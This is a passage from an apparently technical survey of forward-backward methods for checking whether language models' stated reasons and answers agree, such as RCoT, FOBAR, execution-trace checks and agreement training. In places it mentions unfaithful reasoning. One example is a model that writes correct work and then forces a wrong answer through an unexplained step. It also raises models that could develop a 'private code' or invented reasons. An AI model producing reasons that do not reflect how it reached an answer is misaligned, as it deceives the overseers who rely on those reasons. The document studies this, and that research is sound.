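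The opposite problem is that sound reasons omit details of the question. A correct solution to Rebecca's problem, 9 ÷ 3 = 3, doesn't use the bananas or marbles, so a reconstruction can leave them out harmlessly. In another problem, Mary received 18 new plants yesterday, already has 2 on each of 40 window ledges, and plans to give away one from each ledge. ChatGPT left out the 18 new plants and answered 40 instead of 58. A checker has to know which details matter to tell whether an omission is harmful, and that is a large part of solving the problem. RCoT leaves that judgement to the model that wrote the solution.

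Xue and colleagues tested only errors about the content of the problem. They didn't test whether a reconstruction can reveal a cause that the solution never mentions, such as a hint in the prompt.

### Recovering a hidden number

In *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) wanted a simpler comparison. They thought RCoT's long checking procedure could introduce its own mistakes, whereas a program can compare two numbers without error. Their method, FOBAR, starts like self-consistency. The model solves the problem several times, and each answer gets a forward score, P_F, equal to its share of the solutions.

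A program then replaces one number in the problem with x, supplies one of the candidate answers and asks the model for x. It does this for every number and every candidate, eight times each. A candidate's backward score, P_B, is its share of all the successful recoveries. The final score is

P(answer) ∝ P_F(answer)^α × P_B(answer)^(1−α)

where α sets the weight of the forward direction. Jiang and colleagues used α = 0.5, but found that the results changed little over a wide range. The formula has the same form as the one for Reverse Reward, with counts of answers in place of token probabilities.

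Here is what an error-free solver would recover in the pens problem:

| Hidden number | Recovered from 28 | Recovered from 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 |

Working backward from the correct answer recovers all three numbers, while working backward from the wrong one recovers none. This check can overturn a majority vote. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. Of 40 solutions, 24 gave the answer 23 and 16 gave the correct answer, 21. Working backward from 21 led to a sum of 69 in all ten attempts, while working backward from 23 always led to 75, so FOBAR chose 21.

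FOBAR can catch the arithmetic slips that RCoT misses. If the model writes 36 − 8 = 26, then solving 3x − 8 = 26 gives a box of 11⅓ pens instead of 12. But the backward step uses only the solution's answer, not its reasons. If a solution misreads both numbers and has 3 × 10 = 30 and 30 − 2 = 28, FOBAR would accept it because 28 is correct, while RCoT would probably flag the boxes of 10 and the 2 pens. A good FOBAR score is therefore hardly any evidence about the stated reasons.

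The backward check can also fail when the model repeats a mistake. For example, a model that reads 12 as 10 in both directions would calculate 3 × 12 − 8 as 22 instead of 28. With 3 hidden, it solves 10x − 8 = 22 and recovers 3. With 8 hidden, it solves 30 − x = 22 and recovers 8. Only hiding 12 exposes the error, because the model then gets 10. The wrong answer gets a higher backward score because it has two recoveries, while the correct answer has one.

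Something like this may happen in practice. Jiang and colleagues found that wrong answers led to the hidden number about half as often as correct ones did. The difference is useful, but some wrong answers still led to it.

The table compares the average accuracy of FOBAR and self-consistency on AddSub, MultiArith, SingleEQ, SVAMP, GSM8K and AQuA, with the same number of forward solutions for each method. "Longer examples" means the prompt contained worked examples with more steps.

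| Model | Prompt | Self-consistency | Backward score only | FOBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Standard | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| | Longer examples | 83.2 | 81.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Standard | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| | Longer examples | 86.0 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4 | Standard | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| | Longer examples | 91.6 | 91.8 | 91.9 |

The combination always scored higher, but its advantage ranged from about two points for the weakest model to only 0.3 for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues ran each test once, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. FOBAR also needed extra computation for the backward step, although they found that self-consistency stops improving after a certain number of solutions. On AQuA, which had the lowest scores, FOBAR matched self-consistency exactly in five of the six comparisons.

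A backward check of this kind can only choose among answers the model has already produced. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and the longer examples, self-consistency failed on 505 problems. In 211 of them, none of the model's solutions reached the correct answer. FOBAR reduced the other 294 failures to 240.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, FOBAR also scored higher than RCoT's published results on all five data sets that both papers used. On GSM8K, FOBAR got 87.4% and RCoT got 84.6%. However, self-consistency alone beat RCoT on four of the five, so most of FOBAR's lead over RCoT probably came from sampling more solutions.

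The method works best when the answer reveals a lot about the question. Suppose the pens question had been whether the teacher has more than 20 pens left. Both 28 and 22 lead to "yes", and any box of 10 or more pens would fit that answer, so nobody could recover the 12 from it. Written reasons might still contain the 12, which gives RCoT an advantage. Numbers that the solution doesn't use cause a milder problem. Rebecca's 99 bananas cannot be worked out from any answer, so hiding the 99 should not favour one candidate over another.

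Outside mathematics, someone also has to decide which word to hide. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the model joins the last letters of several names. They hid a name such as "Erika" and had the model choose between it and "Dqhjz", which they made by shifting each letter. With the standard prompt, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.6%. They left broader tests of common-sense reasoning for later work because the words that matter in those questions are harder to identify.

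### Generating questions that draw a contradiction

A backward model can also generate new questions to test an explanation. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) used one in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* to search for cases where a model's explanations contradict each other.

Camburu and colleagues tested a model that takes a premise and a hypothesis and generates an explanation of how the two are related. A separate network then uses only the explanation to classify whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained a backward model, which they call a reverse explainer, to generate the hypothesis from the premise and the explanation. It recovered the exact original wording in 32.78% of test cases.

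The search has four steps:

1. The model explains its decision about a premise and a hypothesis.
2. Simple rules turn the explanation into statements that conflict with it. One rule deletes "not". Another swaps sentence patterns, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. The reverse explainer reads the premise with each conflicting statement and writes a hypothesis that might lead the model to produce that statement.
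4. The original model explains its decision about the new hypothesis. If its explanation exactly matches one of the conflicting statements, the search has found a contradiction.

In one case, the premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis was that he was outside in the snow, the model accepted it and generated the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. When the reverse explainer shortened the hypothesis to "The guy is outside", the model rejected it and generated the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside.

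The search started from 9,824 test cases and found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations, or 540 after removing duplicates. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of the distinct pairs by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses to be realistic. That suggests about 443 realistic pairs, a success rate of 4.51%. The true rate of contradictions could well be higher, because the search counted only exact matches and used very simple rules. Three manual searches of the model's output found no contradictions.

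Two explanations can contradict each other and both be faithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers two questions about the same picture. It detects a dog when the question is about animals, but not when the question is about huskies. Its first explanation says there is a dog and its second says there is no dog, and each accurately reports what the model detected.

The tested model's final decision depended only on its explanation, so the explanation had at least played a part in producing the decision. Faulty reasoning therefore seems a more likely cause of the contradictions than invented reasons, though this doesn't settle how the model arrived at each explanation. Finding no contradictions wouldn't show that a model's stated reasons are its real ones either, because a model that gives the same false reason every time never contradicts itself.

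### Checking both directions against a running program

All these methods compare a model's output with the question or with more model output. For computer code, researchers can also run the program and record what it does as evidence. *Think Like You Execute* (Thakur, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses these records, called execution traces, to check explanations in both directions.

To get reliable training data, the team had a language model write five possible programs and 25 tests for each programming problem. They kept the program and tests with the most agreement among them, then ran the program with a tool that recorded which lines were executed and how the variables' values changed.

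A model turned each trace into two explanations, a forward one from input to output and a backward one from output to input. From each sentence, a language model extracted the variable names, values and branching decisions, and the system looked for them in the corresponding part of the trace. The system also compared each explanation's final input or output with the recorded one. The checks rejected about 30% of the samples, and 54,000 verified examples remained.

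Such a check can catch an explanation that sounds reasonable to anyone who hasn't run the program but contradicts the trace. In one example, a program looks for a peak in the list 1, 3, 5, 4, 2. It compares the 5 with the 4 after it, then narrows its search to the left. An unchecked explanation from a language model described the program as comparing the 5 with the 3 before it and moving right.

Thakur and colleagues then trained two models on a selection of 25,000 problems. LiveCodeBench and one half of CruxEval test whether a model can predict a program's output, and the other half of CruxEval tests whether it can predict the input. The scores are percentages:

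| Model | Training | LiveCodeBench, output | CruxEval, output | CruxEval, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | None | 18.3 | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| | Forward | 44.9 | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| | Backward | 35.4 | 39.3 | 41.5 |
| | Both | 44.3 | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 46.3 | 45.3 | 47.5 |
| | Forward | 67.0 | 57.5 | 59.8 |
| | Backward | 57.5 | 50.4 | 61.2 |
| | Both | 68.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |

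Training in both directions gave the best result in five of six comparisons, beating the better single direction by 0.6 to 3 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra text, because each two-way example contained two explanations. Training in just one direction, whichever it was, gave most of the improvement. Forward explanations helped the models predict inputs almost as much as backward explanations did.

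How much the traces help is less clear than Thakur and colleagues suggest. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen scored 59.3% after training on explanations that another language model had selected, without traces. Explanations based on traces, but with only one program and one test per problem, raised the score to 62.1%. Choosing the program and tests by agreement then raised it to 68.2%. In this comparison, explaining more reliable code helped more than switching to traces.

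The backward check is also stricter than it should be. As with the yes-or-no question about pens, more than one input can produce the same output. A program that returns the length of a list returns 3 for any list of three items, but the check accepts only the input recorded in the test.

The main limitation for faithfulness is that an execution trace records only what the program did. A verified explanation accurately describes the program, but a trained model that writes a similar explanation may have predicted the output in some other way. Thakur and colleagues measured how well the trained Qwen model's reasoning steps fitted its final answers. This measure separated correct answers from incorrect ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.567, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

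### Reasons written to fit a wrong answer

Teachers often know that a pupil got a problem wrong without knowing why. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, used a language model to write possible explanations for wrong answers. They needed to make sure that each explanation led to the pupil's answer, and that the model hadn't solved the problem correctly and forced the wrong answer at the end.

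Claude Sonnet 4 produced an example of the second kind. In the problem, Julia bought a package of spoons, got 5 more from her husband, used 3 and had 12 when she set the table. She must have bought 10, but the pupil's answer was 4. Claude wrote the correct equation, x − 3 + 5 = 12, and solved it to get x = 10. It then subtracted 6 to get 4, with a vague remark about the spoons Julia had used.

To catch cases like this, Ikram and colleagues use a test they call forward consistency. They hide the final answer, give the problem and the rest of the reasons to another model, and tell it to continue the work without correcting mistakes. The reasons pass if this model reaches the pupil's wrong answer. In the pens example, "3 boxes of 10 pens make 30, and she gives away 8" should lead to 22 and pass. A correct calculation that reaches 28 and then needs an unexplained step to get to 22 should fail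 if that step is hidden.

The team had Claude Sonnet 4 write 12 explanations for each wrong answer, in the voice of a confident 12- or 13-year-old. A second model gave 67.3% of the 26,584 explanations the highest score for realism, but only 42.9% passed the forward-consistency test. So at least 24% got the top realism score but failed to lead to the answer they were supposed to explain. This illustrates why Jacovi and Goldberg warned against judging explanations by how convincing they are.

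The test may also have failed some good explanations. On a separate set of wrong answers that already came with reasoning, the checking model reached the intended answer only 70.2% of the time.

That checker was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which the team had trained to follow flawed reasoning. Larger models did worse because they corrected the mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the pupil's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 70.4%, even though it had been told to preserve every error. Adding a few examples to the prompt barely helped. The best model without special training, gpt-oss-20b, reached the intended answer 61.7% of the time.

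This could also be a problem for reconstruction, because a backward model that corrects a mistake hides it. RCoT's backward model isn't given the original problem, so it has no basis for correcting the number of pens in a box to 12, but it can correct the number of days in a week from general knowledge. If a solution to the egg problem counted eight days in a week, a strong model might rebuild the question with seven, and the rebuilt question would match the original despite the error.

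An explanation can pass the forward-consistency test without describing what the pupil did. After filtering, Ikram and colleagues had 3,453 explanations for 1,848 problems, and 52.6% of the problems had at least two different mistakes that led to the same wrong answer. In the pens problem, a pupil who reads 12 as 10 gets 30 − 8 = 22, and a pupil who reads 8 as 14 gets 36 − 14 = 22. Both explanations would pass, and we can't tell from the answer alone which one is true.

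## Training forward and backward models to agree

RCoT, FOBAR and Reverse Reward all compare the two directions once training is over. A developer can also make the comparison part of training, so that the models learn to agree. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce a quantity called the loss. With an agreement term, the loss for a training text x has three parts:

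loss = −log P_forward(x) − log P_backward(x) + β × D

The first part is small when the forward model gives the text a high probability, and the second is small when the backward model does. D measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and the weight β sets how much that difference counts. If β is 0, the models are not trained to agree. If β is very large, they will agree even if that means predicting the text badly. The first two parts are needed because two models that give every token the same probability, whatever the text, would agree perfectly without having learned anything.

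D can compare the two models' predictions for single tokens, their probabilities for whole texts, or the reasons they would write. The choice matters because two error-free models must assign the same probabilities to whole texts, but their token predictions and reasons can differ.

### Agreement on single tokens

Nguyen, Karampatziakis and Chen (2023), in *Meet in the Middle*, compared the two directions at every token. Their forward and backward models share all their parameters, so they are really one bidirectional model, and a marker in the input tells it which way to work. At position i, the forward direction has read the tokens before i and the backward direction has read the tokens after it. Each gives a probability to every token z that could stand there, and the disagreement is

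D_i = ½ × Σ_z | P_forward(z | tokens before i) − P_backward(z | tokens after i) |

This is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. Suppose a word is missing between "the cat eats" and "eggs". The forward direction gives "three" a probability of 0.5, "fish" 0.3 and "two" 0.2. The backward direction gives "three" 0.6, "fish" 0 and "two" 0.4. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6, and the distance is half of that, or 0.3.

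Nguyen and colleagues summed these distances over all positions and used a β of 0.1. They wanted to learn more from each text. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, while the agreement term compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 for program code. The forward direction never takes later tokens as input, so after training it works like an ordinary language model.

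The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens of code. The baseline was a forward model trained to fill gaps using texts whose middle part had been moved to the end. The table gives the percentage of problems the largest models solved at the first attempt. In the first two tests the model writes a program from a description, and in the third it fills in missing lines.

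| Test | Baseline | Meet in the Middle |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 28.5 | 30.7 |
| MBPP | 38.2 | 42.2 |
| HumanEval Infilling | 22.8 | 26.3 |

Models trained on ordinary English also predicted text better than the baseline. However, unlike Meet in the Middle, the baseline had neither the agreement term nor training in predicting tokens backward. Nguyen and colleagues tested the agreement term on its own only for filling gaps, where removing it lowered the largest model's score from 26.3 to 23.2 and the two smaller models' scores by about three points each. For writing programs from start to finish, it is unclear whether the gain came from the agreement term or just from training in both directions.

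The agreement is also useful when the model fills a gap in a text. One direction extends the text before the gap while the other extends the text after it, working leftward. When a program finds four consecutive tokens that both have generated, it joins the two pieces and checks whether one direction would have generated the other's part. The more alike the two directions are, the sooner they meet. In tests, this method was 3 to 6% faster than the baseline.

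It is less useful as a sign of error, because two exact models can disagree about a token. Suppose every text in a tiny language has two tokens. The first is "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and the second always copies the first. For the text "heads heads", an exact forward model gives the first token a probability of 0.5, because there are no earlier tokens to predict it from. An exact backward model predicts the first token from the second, so it gives the first a probability of 1. The distance between them is 0.5. At the second token the two probabilities are swapped, so the distance is 0.5 again. Yet both models give the whole text its true probability of 0.5.

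The forward and backward models disagree because they are given different parts of the text, so the agreement term penalizes them for a difference that isn't a mistake.

How much harm this does depends on β. In the coin example, a β of 0.1 does none, because the backward model would lose more by becoming less certain than it would save on the agreement term. Suppose instead that the second token copies the first only nine times in ten. The exact backward probability of the matching token is then 0.9, but training settles on the value q that minimises

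−0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q) + β(q − 0.5)

With natural logarithms, that is about 0.89 for a β of 0.1 and 0.68 for a β of 1. A small weight hardly distorts the models, but it allows their disagreement to persist.

### Agreement on whole texts

The coin problem goes away if D compares the probabilities of complete texts. Exact models always agree on those, so any difference means that at least one model is wrong. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used this fact in an earlier method for machine translation, described in *Regularizing Neural Machine Translation by Target-bidirectional Agreement* (2018). They are a different group from the one behind the bidirectional process reward model.

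Both models translate in the same direction, for example from Chinese into English, but the forward model writes the English sentence from first word to last and the backward model writes it from last word to first. A translation model uses the words it has already written to choose the next one, so an early mistake can cause more mistakes later. The forward model therefore tends to produce good beginnings and bad endings, and the backward model does the opposite. In one example, about two tunnels in California, the forward translation began well but ended with "to help a secure water supply in California", while the backward translation ended well but began with "Supporter say the tunnel".

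To measure how far apart the models are, Zhang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible translations y, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on which distribution comes first, so the training objective includes it both ways round. (Nguyen and colleagues chose total variation partly because they suspected that a penalty without a limit could harm the models.)

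Nobody can add up this sum over every possible English sentence, so the method approximates it with translations that the models produce. When it updates the forward model, it does two things besides the usual training on human translations:

- The backward model translates the sentence, and the forward model trains on the result as if it were another example.
- The forward model translates the sentence itself, and training raises or lowers the probability of that translation in proportion to log(P_backward / P_forward).

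In one example, the forward model gives its own translation a probability of 0.02. If the backward model gives it 0.005, the natural logarithm of the backward probability divided by the forward one is −1.39, and training makes the translation less likely. If the backward model gives it 0.04, the logarithm is 0.69, and training makes the translation more likely.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the two models separately, then trained them further in rounds, using a fixed copy of each model to help train the other. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with human ones. On the sentences they used to monitor training, the English–German score was 32.58 before the first round, 33.86 after it, 34.56 after the second and 34.58 after the third. Chinese–English also stopped improving after two rounds. The procedure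 took about twice as long as ordinary training.

The next table compares the method with reranking. In reranking, the forward model is trained without the backward model, which only helps choose among finished translations, much as LEDOM does in Reverse Reward.

| Test | Forward model alone | Reranking | Trained to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, Chinese–English (average) | 40.28 | 41.51 | 43.01 |
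| WMT 2017, English–German | 25.48 | 25.93 | 27.18 |
| WMT 2017, Chinese–English | 23.01 | 23.59 | 25.38 |

Training for agreement gained more than twice as much as reranking on all three, probably because reranking can only choose among existing translations, which may all have bad endings. The advantage also grew with sentence length, as expected if training for agreement reduces the build-up of mistakes.

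But some of the gain may come from giving each model additional translations to learn from, after discarding those with a BLEU score of 30 or less against the human version. The experiments didn't include a second forward model that supplied filtered translations in the same way, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on the backward order.

Neither this method nor Meet in the Middle involves stated reasons, and neither experiment measured faithfulness. One could apply whole-text agreement to a text containing a question, reasons and an answer, but the result, like the score in Reverse Reward, would depend only on the text, not on how a model reached the answer.

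### Agreement on reasons

A third kind of agreement term compares reasons written without knowing the answer to reasons written knowing it. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two models for this. The forward model reads a question, then writes reasons and an answer. The backward model reads the question and a correct answer, then writes reasons that could connect them. Both models write in the normal word order.

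Let p stand for the forward model's probabilities and q for the backward model's. The aim is to make the correct answer more likely. Many different reasons could lead to it, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The number of possible reasons is far too large to add up. The backward model makes the problem manageable by suggesting reasons that are worth considering. To bring it in, one multiplies and divides each term by q:

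log p(y | x) = log Σ_z q(z | x, y) × [ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) / q(z | x, y) ]

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average, taken over reasons that the backward model writes. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a rule known as Jensen's inequality. For the numbers 1 and 100, for instance, the average is 50.5, whose base-10 logarithm is 1.7, while the average of the two logarithms is 1. Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

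log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[ log p(y | x, z) ] − KL( q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x) )

Here E_q is the average over the backward model's reasons. The first term is high when those reasons make the correct answer likely. The second, an agreement term, penalises the backward model for reasons that the forward model would be unlikely to write. Its weight of 1 comes from the derivation, so nobody has to choose a β.

A small example shows what this objective rewards. Suppose that a forward model has two ways to tackle a problem. It makes a rough guess 80% of the time, which leads to the correct answer one time in ten. The other 20% of the time it works through the problem carefully, which leads to the correct answer nine times in ten. The probability of a correct answer is

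0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26

Given that the answer was correct, the probability that the model guessed falls to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and the probability that it worked carefully rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. These are the exact backward probabilities. The forward probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2. Both distributions are correct, but they differ a lot because the answer is evidence about the reasons and only the backward model receives it as input.

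The following table shows the bound for three possible backward models, with natural logarithms and rounded figures. The true value of log p(y | x) is log 0.26, or −1.35.

| Backward model writes | Average log p(y \| x, z) | KL from the forward model | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% guesses, 20% careful work | −1.86 | 0 | −1.86 |
| 31% guesses, 69% careful work | −0.78 | 0.57 | −1.35 |
| Careful work only | −0.11 | 1.61 | −1.71 |

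The backward model in the first row agrees perfectly with the forward model and gives the worst bound. The backward model in the last row always generates the better method, but the forward model rarely uses that method on its own, so the penalty is large. The exact backward distribution gives the best bound, which equals the true value. In general, the gap between the bound and the true value is the KL divergence from the backward model to the exact backward distribution.

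The two models can come closer together if the forward model then learns from the backward model's reasons. If it copied the 31/69 split, its probability of a correct answer would rise to about 0.65. The exact backward distribution would move too, to about 5% guesses and 95% careful work, and the KL divergence between the two would fall from 0.57 to 0.22. With more rounds, both would end up with careful work almost every time. They would agree because training had changed how the forward model works, so their agreement would say little about the reasons it used before. (Agreement that training has rewarded is also weaker evidence in general.)

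By the same arithmetic, a developer who treats this kind of agreement as a sign of faithfulness can mistake an unfaithful model for a faithful one, and the reverse. Suppose the model ignores its written reasons and takes the answer straight from the question. Then p(y | x, z) is the same whatever the reasons are, say 0.26 after a guess and 0.26 after careful work. The answer therefore gives no information about the reasons, so the exact backward distribution is still 0.8 and 0.2, and the two directions agree perfectly. When the reasons do affect the answer, as in the original example, exact models disagree.

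### How variational reasoning works in practice

Zhou and colleagues don't train the backward model on the bound directly. Doing so had unexpected results in their pilot experiments, and they explain that a backward model can take shortcuts, such as copying the answer into the reasons. On the egg problem from earlier, it could just write "the answer is 21." That would make 21 very likely but teach the forward model nothing about how to find it. If both models trained together, such a shortcut could also become a private code between them.

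Reversing the KL divergence between the backward model and the exact backward distribution avoids this. The forward model then writes the backward model's training examples without seeing the answer. Each example is weighted by how often its reasons lead to a correct answer, so the backward model learns to imitate the successful ones.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. They train a forward model on 16,710 mathematics and programming problems, each with long reasons written by a stronger model.
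2. They train a backward model on the same problems, starting from the same base model but with separate parameters.
3. The backward model writes eight responses to each problem, and a program gives each response a weight.
4. They train a final forward model on the original responses and, for each problem, the backward model's response with the highest weight.

The agreement term enters in step 3, which weights each response by the estimated chance that its reasons lead to a correct answer, multiplied by the ratio p(z | x) / q(z | x, y). This ratio is low for reasons that only someone who knew the answer would be likely to write. A long text makes it extreme. If the forward model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 10% lower than the backward model does, the ratio is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the average ratio per token, which here is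 0.9. This makes the method workable but penalizes disagreement much less than the bound does, so the chance of a correct answer will often matter more.

The table compares average accuracy with that of models trained only on the original responses. "Other tests" cover programming, science and general knowledge.

| Base model | Tests | Original responses only | Variational reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
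| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| | Other tests | 40.4 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 58.5 | 62.8 |
| | Other tests | 49.5 | 54.7 |

With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the gain in mathematics was smaller, from 70.3 to 72.0.

The final models trained on two responses per problem instead of one, so part of the improvement could come from more training text. But when Zhou and colleagues hid the answer from the backward model, the 4B model scored only 48.2 in mathematics and 37.8 on the other tests, worse than with no added responses. Access to the answer evidently helped the backward model write more useful reasons.

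These results measure accuracy, not faithfulness. The method does at least select reasons that make a correct answer likely when the forward model reads them. Finding out whether the trained model relies on the reasons it writes for a new question would take a separate test, such as changing a step in them and checking whether the answer changes.

### Learning both directions without an agreement term

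A model can also be trained in both directions without any penalty for disagreement. *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called RevThink, in which a large teacher model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, prepares examples for a smaller student model. For example, the original question might be how many apples John and Emma have together if John has 3 and Emma has 2. The teacher writes the solution, then writes and solves a backward question, which is how many apples John has if they have 5 together and Emma has 2.

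The student has three tasks, and the loss is the average of its losses on them:

- read the original question and write the forward solution
- read the original question and write the backward question
- read the backward question and write its solution

The method checks consistency only when the teacher prepares the data. The teacher discards an example if the forward solution doesn't reach the known answer, or if it judges that the backward solution conflicts with the original question. The student's loss doesn't compare its forward and backward work. After training, the student solves questions only in the forward direction.

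Chen and colleagues tested two students on eight sets of questions about common sense, mathematics, tables, logic and dates. The strongest alternative gave the student a second correct forward solution to each question instead of the backward material. The figures are average percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 46.8 |
| One forward solution | 56.1 | 54.7 |
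| Two forward solutions | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| RevThink | 63.2 | 61.2 |

RevThink's lead over two forward solutions is uneven. For each model, about half of the lead comes from a single dataset: questions about dates for Mistral (70.4% against 49.1%) and questions about tables for Gemma (84.7% against 65.9%). On GSM8K, Mistral gained less than two points and Gemma lost less than one. The GSM8K results are odd if the benefit comes from reversing problems, since arithmetic word problems are among the easiest to reverse. However, the results on a harder mathematics dataset do fit that explanation. Gains were largest in areas such as algebra and counting and were not significant in number theory, where Chen and colleagues say problems are harder to reverse.

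Student models trained only to solve backward questions did worst of all the variants, and sometimes worse than before training. Chen and colleagues suggest that backward questions differ too much from the ones in the test. Adding only the task of writing backward questions to forward training helped, and all three tasks together worked best.

In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose whether to work forward or backward on each problem. DeepSeek-R1 generated backward questions and solved them by working from the goal to the known facts. The researchers trained the model on easier problems and then harder ones, along with some forward solutions. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct answers and for starting in the direction that a separate classifier labelled suitable. The best model, based on Qwen3-14B, worked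 backward on 12% of GSM8K problems, 30% of problems in the harder MATH-500 set, and 79% of a set of backward questions.

Its average accuracy over four tests was 87.9%. The paper gives 87.4% for the original Qwen3-14B, but the individual scores average 86.8%, so the gain is 1.1 points rather than 0.5. Responses became about 31% shorter, which the training encouraged by giving correct answers a higher reward when the response was short. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on three groups of problems, 171 in total, taken from public tests and considered better suited to backward reasoning. The average over the three groups rose from 80.7% to 85.1%, but this amounts to only five more correct answers.

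Most of the improvement came in the reinforcement-learning stage. Before it, the 8B model scored 82.0%, slightly below the 82.7% it had scored without any of this training, and afterwards it scored 84.7%. The stage-by-stage results don't separate the effect of backward reasoning from that of reinforcement learning in general. The model also works in only one direction on each problem, so it produces no second version of its reasons to compare with the first. Like RevThink, this work is meant to improve accuracy, and neither experiment tested whether the stated reasons were faithful.

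### Training a model to check its own answers

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained the two directions separately to see what each contributes. Their backward task is closer to grading than to reconstruction. The model reads a problem and a proposed answer, checks the answer in writing, and ends with "PASS" or "FAIL".

The training used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, measured against the original model's probabilities. In the forward pairs, the better response was a correct solution and the worse one an incorrect solution to the same problem. In the backward pairs, the better response was a check with the right verdict and the worse one a check with the wrong verdict. The training problems came from GSM8K, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B.

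| Training | Correct answers | Own wrong answers it failed | Own correct answers it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Forward only | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| Backward only | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Forward training improved the answers and backward training hardly affected them, so Nikazad and Ramanujan conclude that solving and checking are separate skills. But the samples were small, with 350 problems for the first two models and 250 for the third. The forward gain of 3.5 points amounts to 12 problems, which could be due to chance.

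The second column is more worrying for anyone who wants a model to check itself. Before training, the model rejected about two thirds of its own wrong answers, and after either kind of training it rejected fewer than half. These percentages come from only 59, 47 and 41 wrong answers respectively, but the drop is large and similar after both kinds of training. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training made the model more confident in its output.

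After backward training, the model also rejected fewer correct answers. The paper describes this as better calibration, but a simpler explanation is that the model became more lenient. It rejected about 23% of all its answers before training and 11% after, calculated from the paper's percentages. Its rejections became more reliable, as about two thirds of the rejected answers were wrong, up from half, but it achieved this by letting more mistakes through.

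Of the experiments on two-way training, this one comes closest to testing a check, because it measured how often the model caught its own errors. It didn't measure faithfulness, because the verdict covers only the final answer, not how the model reached it.

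## Rebuilding a model's internal state from a written explanation

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, work with a model's activations, whereas the methods in the last three sections work with its input or output text. In an autoencoder, one model compresses data and another restores it. Here the compressed form is a description in English.

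A Transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. An activation here is the list for one token at one layer. It usually contains thousands of numbers (3,584 in the open model Qwen2.5-7B). The team mostly used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The method uses three copies of the same language model:

- The target model is the one under investigation. Its parameters stay fixed.
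- The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a prompt that asks for a description. It then writes a few short passages, up to about 500 tokens in all.
- The reconstructor reads the description, without the activation or the original text, and computes a new list of numbers. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

The reconstructor is the backward model, and the list it computes is the reconstruction.

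In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times. Claude then ended the second line with "rabbit".

### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the loss is

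L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² means the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The team first scales every activation to a length of 1. To make the loss easier to interpret, they report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean of all the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. For example, if a two-number activation is (0.6, 0.8), its reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6) and the mean is (0.2, 0.4), then the reconstruction's squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and the mean's is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The FVE for this activation is 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75.

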